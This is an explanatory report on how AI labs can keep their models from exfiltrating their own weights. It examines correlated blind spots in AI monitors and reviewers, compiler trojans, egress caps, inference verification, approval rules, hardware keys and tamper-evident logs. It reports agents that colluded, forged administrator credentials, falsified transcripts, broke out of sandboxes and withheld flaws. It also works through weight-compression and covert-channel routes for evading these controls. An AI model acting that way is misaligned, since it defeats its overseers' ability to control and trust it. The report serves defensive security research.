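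Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 give some idea of how much copies of a model overlap in what they find. The model discovered a new vulnerability in 5% of open-source projects with one attempt per project, and in just over 33% with 30 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 5% chance on every project, 30 attempts would have found a new vulnerability in about 79% of projects.

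Shared blind spots may explain only part of the gap, because some projects may have contained no new vulnerability that the model could find. But the model showed a similar pattern with vulnerabilities that were known to exist. It reproduced 28.9% of them in one attempt under a tight cost limit, and 66.7% in 30 attempts without the limit. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every target, 30 of them would have reproduced nearly all the vulnerabilities. Some targets were much harder than others for this model. Repeated runs of one model therefore succeed and fail on many of the same targets, so an estimate based on two runs will tend to be too low.

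Comparing lists cannot reveal flaws that both reviewers withhold. Suppose the code contains 105 flaws, and two instances search independently but withhold the same five. Their lists could still match those in the first column of the table, which give an estimate of 100. Only a reviewer that does not share this policy of withholding, such as one from another developer, has a chance of reporting those five.

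### Trusting the tools that check the code

The dangers described so far come from flaws in the code or from the model's failure to report them. A model that also maintains the tools for building and checking code could cause a problem that reviewers would not find by reading the code carefully.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into the binary code a computer runs. Compilers are usually written in source code too, and an existing version translates the next.

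In Thompson's argument, an attacker first alters the compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this, so the attacker makes a second alteration, which recognises when the compiler is translating its own source code and adds both alterations to the result. The attacker then builds this compiler once and deletes the changes from the source. The source code of both the compiler and the password program is now clean, but every new compiler built with the old one still adds the back door. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect people from using untrusted code.

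David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, described a reply he called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester needs a second compiler from a different origin and proceeds as follows.

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler that should behave as that source code specifies, although its binary code will look different.
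2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces when it translates its own source code.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two results should be identical, because the same source code determined how both were made. If it has been adding something, they will differ. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including GCC. The second compiler can have bugs or even contain malicious code, as long as nothing in it would affect this test in the same way as the suspect one.

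Thompson's argument implies that if one model maintains both a sandbox and the tools that check it, a person could read every line of the sandbox's code, find nothing wrong, and still be running a program that behaves differently from that code. A lab would have to worry about more than compilers. A test runner could report a pass regardless of the result, and a log viewer could omit entries. A change to the automated reviewer's instructions could make it ignore some kinds of flaw. Nothing public suggests that a model has tampered with a lab's tools in this way, but the concern is that the lab might not be able to verify its sandbox if one did.

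A model can also affect its successors through their training data, which is closer to the self-copying part of Thompson's attack. An aim passed on this way would not appear in any source code. Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 might poison data it wrote or edited for later models. Anthropic had seen essentially no sign of a motive to do so. It also thought the task would be delicate, because the model would have to insert enough bad data to change its successor without anyone noticing, while ordinary training on clean data worked against it. A model's influence on its successor is much less reliable than that of Thompson's compiler, which copies its back door perfectly every time, though Anthropic's automatic filters covered much, but not all, of the training data.

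A lab can apply Wheeler's reply directly by rebuilding its sandbox software and monitoring tools with a compiler that its model has never maintained, and checking that the programs it runs match their source code. The build process must give exactly the same output each time, which is achievable with some engineering work.

A match would not show that the source code is safe. If the model wrote a flaw into it, or found one and said nothing, both compilers will faithfully translate the flaw. A lab also cannot compare two code reviews bit by bit, because two honest reviewers will produce different lists of problems. Wheeler's condition for the second compiler does apply to reviewers, however. A second reviewer can be imperfect and still be valuable, as long as it would not fail in the same way as the first. A copy of the first reviewer is the candidate that most clearly fails this condition.

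### What a lab would lose by leaving its model out

The model's work can help against human thieves even if the model is not trustworthy. Once engineers fix a flaw it reported, the flaw is closed to everyone, including the model. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, in which it searched some of the world's most important software, and progress became limited by how fast people could patch them. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a page about a product that searches customers' code, reports that the company's earlier research found over 500 unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, some of which had survived decades of expert review.

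These are the developer's own counts, and they do not measure what share of the existing flaws the models found. In Claude Security, Claude also rechecks its findings and discards the ones it decides are false. Rechecking saves people a good deal of work, but it only removes findings, so it cannot recover a flaw that Claude missed or withheld in the first search.

There is less evidence on how well models fix flaws. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write patches, then had Claude compare them with patches written by people. Claude judged 15% to be equivalent. That figure probably understates the model's success, because a flaw often has more than one correct fix, but it also relies on Claude's judgement of its own work. Anthropic staff checked some of the best-scoring patches by hand and agreed with Claude's judgement.

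Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes addressed reliability problems rather than security flaws, so the improvement was easy to measure. A security fix may have no error rate to track, so the lab has to test whether the attack still works.

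Suppose a sandbox has 100 flaws, and the model reports 70, misses 25 and withholds 5. After the lab fixes the 70, a thief has 30 flaws left to exploit, instead of the 100 that would remain if the lab hadn't used the model. The thief may well have a capable model too, since OpenAI expects many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

Leaving the model out of the review might not even make the lab safer from it. A misaligned model that could read the sandbox's code while doing other work could search for the same flaws, and there would be 100 of them instead of 30. Leaving it out would help only if the lab also kept the code away from it. That is difficult at a company where the model writes most of the code, though it may be possible for a small core of the most sensitive systems.

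Letting the model write fixes is riskier than letting it only search for flaws, because each fix is an opportunity to add a new flaw. Repeating the original attack would not reveal the new flaw. Anthropic's "invariant tests", which run automatically on new infrastructure code where appropriate, are a partial safeguard. For example, if two machines should never be able to exchange network traffic, a test tries to send some and rejects the change if the traffic gets through. Such a test catches a violation whether it came from a careless engineer or a scheming model, without relying on a reviewer to notice it. But the tests cover only the rules that someone thought to write down, and the lab would have to keep the model from editing the tests.

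## Adding a different checker: other models, people and outside investigators

If a lab cannot rely on a model to check its own copies, it can use a different checker, ideally one that fails on different cases. Software engineers tried something similar decades ago to make programs more reliable, a method called N-version programming. Separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, which ran side by side and voted on each output. If the versions failed independently, the majority would hardly ever be wrong.

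### Separately written programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a trusted reference version.

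Each of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests, eight programs failed. Even if every program had failed on 1% of the tests, with independent failures eight would have failed on the same test in only about one experiment in 5,000.

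When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recently repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with a similar result. They gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common fault, which many programs shared, was using the circle that passes through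 three points where the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them.

Switching to a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%) failed exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. About 32% of groups failed at least once, and none failed on more than 419 tests. If each of those groups had failed on 419 tests, the average would have been 132, so nearly all the remaining failures probably came from one shared mistake.

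*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. On this evidence, a different model is a better second checker than a copy of the same model, but it is still far from independent.

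### How alike different models' mistakes are

Models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions or judge other models' work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if the models had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and it rose by more than 5 points with each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. In a larger set of 349 models, the same-company difference was about 7 points.

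Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is the agreement expected between two independent models of the same accuracy, so κ is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers, including their mistakes, become more alike. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

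Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for their accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. A monitor could be lenient in the same way towards an agent with different weights if the two tend to reason alike.

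Newer models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
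|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six frontier judges, changing the supplier made almost no difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 for pairs from different companies and was 0.40 for pairs of Google models.

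Other recent studies also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

All these studies used exam questions, short programs or comparisons between answers, so their figures will not apply exactly to a monitor reading an agent's session. They also measured honest mistakes rather than deliberate collusion. A rival's model could share many of the guard's blind spots and still have no reason to help the guard's weights escape, so switching to another developer's model probably protects a lab better against collusion than against shared blind spots.

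### Shared training data and distillation

Nobody has fully explained why models from competing companies make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a common misconception in that text can reach all of them. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This can pass on the second model's errors along with its knowledge.

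Outsiders often cannot tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. If a lab had used those two as independent checkers, the second would have added almost nothing.

Distillation within a company cannot explain all the similarity, because Goel and colleagues found their trend among models from different developers. Question difficulty doesn't explain it well either. When Hossain and colleagues controlled for how hard the small judges found each item, the correlation between frontier judges stayed the same on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

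Shared training is a particular problem if a lab uses one of its own older models as the checker. Labs use their current models to write and grade training material for later ones, so the older model may have helped train the agent it now monitors and may have passed on some of its habits, even though the two have different weights. Claude Opus 4.6, which monitored Mythos Preview, also wrote or edited data for later Anthropic models, possibly including Mythos Preview.

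### Trust against capability

A weaker model, such as an older one from the same lab or a small one from elsewhere, is easier to trust because it is less likely to have the skills to collude deliberately. If it has been in use for a year or more, the lab also has a long record of its behavior. OpenAI already has older models read sessions alongside its strongest ones.

However, a weaker model misses more. It can read every step of a clever plan without understanding what the steps are for. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one, while another model reviewed their actions and tried to detect it. The monitor's performance depended on how strong it was relative to the agent.

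Hossain and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how these effects balance. Their small judges were wrong 34% of the time, but the correlation between the small judges' errors and the frontier judges' was only 0.07. Suppose that a guard misses 10% of attempts and that a flag from either checker raises the alarm. The formula for joint misses then gives these results:

| Second checker | Attempts it misses | Correlation with the guard | Attempts both miss |
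|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the guard that covers for it | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Frontier model from another developer | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 4.4% |

The small model adds slightly more protection than the frontier model, even though it misses over three times as many attempts. This estimate assumes that errors in comparing answers resemble errors in monitoring, which may not be true. It also leaves out false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged a third of ordinary sessions would be useless to a lab with tens of millions of them. The lab would have to make the checker less sensitive, and it would then miss more than 34% of attempts.

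*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a difference in size can matter more than a difference in developer. Of the six combinations tested, the one with a small model auditing larger models from its own family shared the fewest errors with the larger model judging alone. Using an auditor from another family did not reduce shared errors. Six combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a lab should measure how often two checkers fail together before it pays for a model from another developer.

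The lab also has to decide how to combine the checkers' verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Because a missed escape does far more harm than an unnecessary investigation, a majority should not be able to overrule a checker that raises a flag. But if 15 checkers each independently flagged 1% of ordinary sessions, people would have to review 14% of them. A lab can therefore use only a few checkers, or ones that very rarely raise false alarms.

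### What a rival's model would read

Another developer's frontier model is about as skilled as the guard. None of the lab's agents are copies of it, so it would have less reason than a copy to protect the lab's weights. It might still not report the agents, since agents running on two different OpenAI models worked together in July.

The main drawback of using a rival's model is that it could expose the lab's secrets. To judge whether a session is suspicious, a monitor needs the agent's reasoning, its code and the results of its commands. At a frontier lab, these may reveal unreleased training methods, the layout of the computing clusters and unfixed flaws. If the rival hosts the model, all of this passes through the rival's servers. A contract could forbid the rival from keeping or using the information, but a thief who broke into those servers could still learn a good deal about how to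 reach the lab's weights.

The lab could remove the most sensitive material first, but the monitor might then lack the context it needs. The rival could instead install its model on the lab's network, but that would hand its weights to a competitor. The two companies could also use a neutral third party's computers, which would need protection as strong as the companies' own.

Using a hosted model also makes the lab depend on the provider's decisions. Google may have changed Gemini 3 Flash between two runs of the peer-preservation study. If a provider changed the model a lab used as its monitor, the lab would have to measure the monitor's miss rate again. The provider's filters could also block the work altogether.

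### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

This happened to Hugging Face in July, when its staff were analyzing a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacking agents had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the requests were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

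The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of days. Neither the attackers' data nor the credentials it referred to left the company.

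The switch also avoided a risk that Hugging Face could not have assessed at the time, because it did not know which model was behind the attack. Some of the attackers were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to that model and the filters had let the logs through, the model would have been investigating an attack that copies of it had helped carry out.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident. Refusals are less of a concern for frontier labs, which can turn off the filters on their own models. An open-weight model appeals to these labs because its weights differ from those of their own models, they can use it without sending secrets outside the lab, and it changes only when they change it.

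An open-weight checker has weaknesses too. It may be less capable than the model it watches, and its developer may have trained a hidden weakness into it. Because its weights are public, attackers can study what it misses for as long as they like. The lab can limit the damage by giving the checker no outside connection and no power except to raise flags. It could still miss an attack or waste people's time with false alarms, but it could not send anything out or dismiss another checker's alert. Hugging Face gives no figure for how much GLM-5.2 missed, so its experience is good evidence that the arrangement is practical and fast, but weaker evidence that it is accurate.

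### Narrow classifiers

A narrow classifier checks for one thing, such as an attempt to leave a sandbox. It cannot make plans or carry out other tasks, so deliberate collusion is hardly a concern. It can also be fast enough to stop an action before it happens. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

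A classifier recognises only the kinds of conduct its developers prepared it for. An agent that found a new way to exfiltrate its weights, or persuaded an employee to copy them, might never trigger it. A classifier will also learn the main model's mistakes if the lab uses that model to label the training examples.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges, at grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models, so using a different kind of checker did not make the errors independent. The study could not determine whether the overlap came from similar training or from criteria that human graders interpreted differently.

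### Human staff

A person has no copies among the agents and nothing to gain from the weights surviving. People can also learn things that are not in the records, for example by asking a colleague whether he really requested a change. Human mistakes probably resemble a model's mistakes less than another model's would, although the studies of correlated errors did not test this.

But a person can also overrule a machine that was right. Anthropic's reviewers did this when they dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from. By spring 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each flag.

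The flags were relevant to security, although they were not security alerts. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Wrongly dismissing a flag can therefore contribute to the kind of behavior that monitors must later catch. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

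The reviewers were not necessarily careless. If only one flag in 100 is genuine, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 99% of the time and may not learn of the mistake until something goes wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised in June that there was no need to stop an evaluation after an alert, may have been in a similar position. A lab could counter this by planting genuine-looking cases among the flags, requiring a written reason for each dismissal, and having a second person recheck some dismissals.

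People also can't read many sessions. Anthropic's researchers review around 50 a week by hand, all selected by its monitors. If they chose 50 at random instead, and 10 sessions in a million contained an escape attempt, they would have about a 0.05% chance of finding one in any week. Random reading can show whether the monitors handle common cases properly, but people will usually see a rare attack only if a monitor flags it. Adding human reviewers after the guard therefore does little to catch the cases the guard misses.

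### Outside investigators

Employees may be reluctant to raise an alarm that would delay their company's next model. Outside investigators have less at stake in the launch, and they can find weaknesses that insiders have stopped noticing. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) reported in March that some had since been patched and that none severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring.

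Outsiders can also compare companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR drew on information from several developers and its own tests of their models. It judged that the agents labs used internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

But outsiders can see only what the lab lets them see. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate. It could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 passages. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

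METR took no payment for the work, but it used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that its report could discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, which might leave nobody able to investigate the next incident. METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI was more open than it had originally agreed to be, inviting the investigators back twice after a planned two-day visit and giving them more data each time.

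The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack. Investigators could use another developer's model instead, but they would have to give it the lab's transcripts, which raises the secrecy problem again.

### Embedded evaluators

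In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a lab could test its monitoring as it changes and examine an incident while it is still happening, whereas METR's investigators first arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack.

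As of early November, neither company appears to have announced any evaluators in place under this pledge. METR's publications since the pledge include the three-week test at OpenAI and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These are substantial outside checks, but each covers a limited task or document. Another organisation may have taken on the embedded role, or the work may have begun unannounced.

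Much will depend on the terms of access. The pledges are voluntary, so a company could end the access whenever it chose, which it could not do with a legally required audit. The evaluators would also need to select records themselves and use their own tools, because if they read only the sessions that the lab's guard has flagged, they will miss whatever the guard missed.

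## Limits that do not depend on the model's cooperation

Some safeguards work during an escape attempt without relying on other models, human staff or outside evaluators to judge whether a model's actions are suspicious. A cap on outgoing data slows every transfer, regardless of who started it or why. An encrypted file is useless to anyone without the key, no matter how they obtained the file.

### Egress limits and the size of the weights

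An egress limit works because weights are large. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and that each takes up one byte. The weights then fill 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. If the network lets out 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, the transfer takes

10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

If the model first compresses the weights tenfold, sending them out takes about 28 hours. This example is only an illustration, because developers of closed frontier models do not publish the models' sizes. Anthropic describes the weights it protects as "multi-terabyte". At the same rate, sending three terabytes uncompressed would take nearly 35 days.

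Attackers may achieve more than the tenfold reduction assumed here. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the transfer time from months to days. The main tests used small open models, so the factor for a frontier model is uncertain. With 100-fold compression, the terabyte in the example would take less than three hours to transfer.

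The cap also has to cover the whole network. If each of 1,000 machines may send 1 megabyte a second, together they can send a terabyte in about 17 minutes.

If a terabyte of weights were compressed 100 times, a lab would have to limit total outbound data to about 4 kilobytes a second to make sending them out take 30 days. That limit may be tolerable for a research cluster that has little reason to send data out, but not for servers that answer millions of customers.

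The strictest egress limit is a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A security expert told The Stack, a technology news site, that putting sandboxes behind one is standard practice in high-security tests. Files could then enter the sandbox, but nothing could leave. Putting only the sandbox behind a diode is awkward because the results of an agent's commands have to get back to the model, which usually runs on a different machine. The lab would have to put both machines behind the diode and find another way to collect the test results.

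### Verifying inference

Servers that answer customers have to send data out, and an attacker could hide weights in their ordinary responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against this. It assumes an attacker who fully controls the inference server, which holds the weights and generates responses, and who can change any response before it leaves. An accomplice outside poses as a customer, chooses the prompts and reassembles the weights from the replies. A model that had taken over its own server could act as the attacker.

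The defence generates a response a second time and compares it with the original. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same response. If the attacker has changed some tokens to carry hidden data, the two responses will differ.

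1. The server that customers connect to logs every prompt, response and seed, along with the version of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample of the responses, using a trusted copy of the model.
3. It flags tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce, and the security team investigates significant discrepancies.

Checking a response is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the verification server already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

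Even honest runs do not match perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the software picks. The verifier therefore has to accept any token that rounding could explain, which lets an attacker send a small amount of hidden data. Choosing between two tokens that the verifier would accept can carry one bit, but where it would accept only one, the attacker cannot send anything without risking a flag.

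Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, an attacker avoiding flags could hide weights in less than 0.5% of the outgoing data, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take about a day without verification and more than 200 days with it. The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. Over a million checks of honest outputs, these rates would produce 10,000 and 100 false alarms, respectively.

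The 200-day estimate also holds only if the attacker cannot compress the weights. The table combines the two effects for a 1-terabyte model, and its last two rows are based on a terabyte of responses a day.

| Route out | Uncompressed | 10 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer at 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
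| Hidden in responses, no verification | 1 day | 2.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| Hidden in responses, with verification | 200 days | 20 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |

With the strongest compression, verification gives the lab two days instead of 200. The last two rows, however, show the worst case, in which accomplices receive all of the server's responses. If they received only 1%, each duration in those rows would be 100 times longer.

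An attacker who tried to go faster by sending more hidden data would probably get caught. Even 10 gigabytes of compressed weights would fill a million responses of 10 kilobytes each. A verifier that checked one response in 10,000 would look at about 100 of them.

The verification server must run a copy of the same model, because only the same weights will reproduce the response. Using the same model would be a serious weakness in a code reviewer or a monitor, where the copy could falsify its verdict. Here, ordinary software compares the tokens, and the copy is not asked to judge whether anything looks suspicious.

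The guarantee assumes that the verification server is honest and uncompromised, that nobody can alter the logs unnoticed, and that every response corresponds to a real prompt. It also assumes that the attacker cannot predict or influence which responses the server will check, use side channels such as response timing, or get physical access to the hardware. A model that had taken over only the inference server would fit these assumptions, but a guard that also maintained the verification server would not.

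Rinberg and colleagues also exclude attacks in which the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. If the model wrote hidden data into its answer, the trusted copy would write the same data and the answer would pass. The method can therefore catch a model that tampers with its server's output, but not one that leaks its weights through the answers it normally generates. To leak them this way, the model would first need access to the weight files, because it cannot ordinarily read its own weights while answering.

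Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a leak lasting months or years may not matter, because the stolen model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. That is reasonable if the thief wants a competitive product, but an old copy might be enough for a model trying to preserve itself.

### Two-person authorisation

Two-person authorisation can stop an escape before any data moves. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. A model that had stolen one employee's credentials, or persuaded one to help, would still need the second employee's approval, which copies of the model could not give.

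A rule that requires approval for access to the weights applies only to new requests. The servers that run a model need its weights all the time, so the accounts that operate them have standing access. A model that took over one of these accounts would not need approval. A lab therefore has to reduce the number of accounts with standing access as well as require approval for new requests.

Requests also have to come from a real person. Anthropic's staff log in with hardware security keys, physical devices that a model cannot copy from a hard drive. The model might instead take over a session an employee has already opened. Anthropic limits this by requiring users of its most privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour.

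The second person's approval adds little protection if that person does not understand the request. Suppose one instance of the model writes the request, another summarises it, and the approver reads only the summary. Both people who formally agreed have then relied on the same model.

### Encryption keys held in hardware

A lab can encrypt its weights and keep the key in a chip that uses the key but never reveals it. The chip can also require a machine to prove that it is running approved software before it will decrypt anything. A model that copied the encrypted files would have to get terabytes out of the network, and would be unable to run the files afterward.

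The July incident at OpenAI shows what can happen when software can read a key. According to OpenAI, agents obtained an internal service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. If a chip had held the key, agents in control of the service might still have been able to request signatures, but they could not have copied the key to use later.

Encrypting stored files does not protect weights in use, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to decrypt the weights only inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security priorities, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Both are still work to be done, so a lab should not assume it has this protection. The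 protected part of the processor will also run any software the lab has approved, even if that software has flaws.

### Logs that a model cannot alter

Logs can preserve evidence of weights leaving, though they cannot prevent it. Some of the July agents tried to falsify their transcripts, so a lab should immediately copy each record to a separate system where records can be added but not changed or deleted. A data diode suits this well because it lets records into the archive but lets no commands back through the same connection.

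The lab can also make tampering visible by linking the records together:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each fingerprint hᵢ depends on the current record and the previous fingerprint, so changing one old record changes every fingerprint after it. An auditor who has kept the latest fingerprint somewhere else can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches the saved copy.

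None of this helps if the system never made a record. According to ai.rud.is, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had kept transcripts, though, and found no evidence of concerning misuse when it searched them afterwards. A lab should therefore store the original records separately from the alerts that its software derives from them. It should also number the records and have each machine report at regular intervals, so that it can notice when records are missing.

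### What Anthropic and OpenAI have in place

In May 2025 Anthropic listed egress limits and two-party authorisation among the protections it was introducing for its more capable models. Its February 2026 risk report includes both in a list of ten notable controls on weights. Inference verification is not on the list, although one of the method's authors works at Anthropic.

Several of the controls do more against an outsider than against a model that is already inside.

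| Control | Outsider with stolen credentials | Model running inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Slows the transfer | Slows it equally |
| Second employee's approval | Blocks a single stolen account from gaining new access | Does the same, unless the model controls an account with standing access |
| Access only from approved devices and network locations | Rejects requests from the thief's own machine | Does little if the model is already on an approved machine |
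| Storage restrictions | Keep weights from being saved outside the lab's perimeter | Do the same, but allow copies inside it |
| Separation between parts of the network | Hinders movement towards the weights | Hinders it too, from wherever the model starts |

Anthropic's standard for these protections excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic does not say whether an AI agent could count as one, but a guard with access to those systems would closely fit the definition. The company's August report lists the same ten controls. According to ai.rud.is, the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

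Anthropic tightened its defences further in a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. For most machines, this is stronger than a cap, because someone has to create an exception before any data can leave. Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments, mainly to test how much isolation would slow its staff down. Anthropic says it did not focus on matching physical security.

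After the July incident, OpenAI began moving workloads that run model-written code into more isolated sandboxes and further restricted access to weights. It also added network controls meant to ensure that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. These controls address the weakness the agents exploited when they took over a package service that had its own internet access. Some research workloads were still waiting for upgrades in late August.

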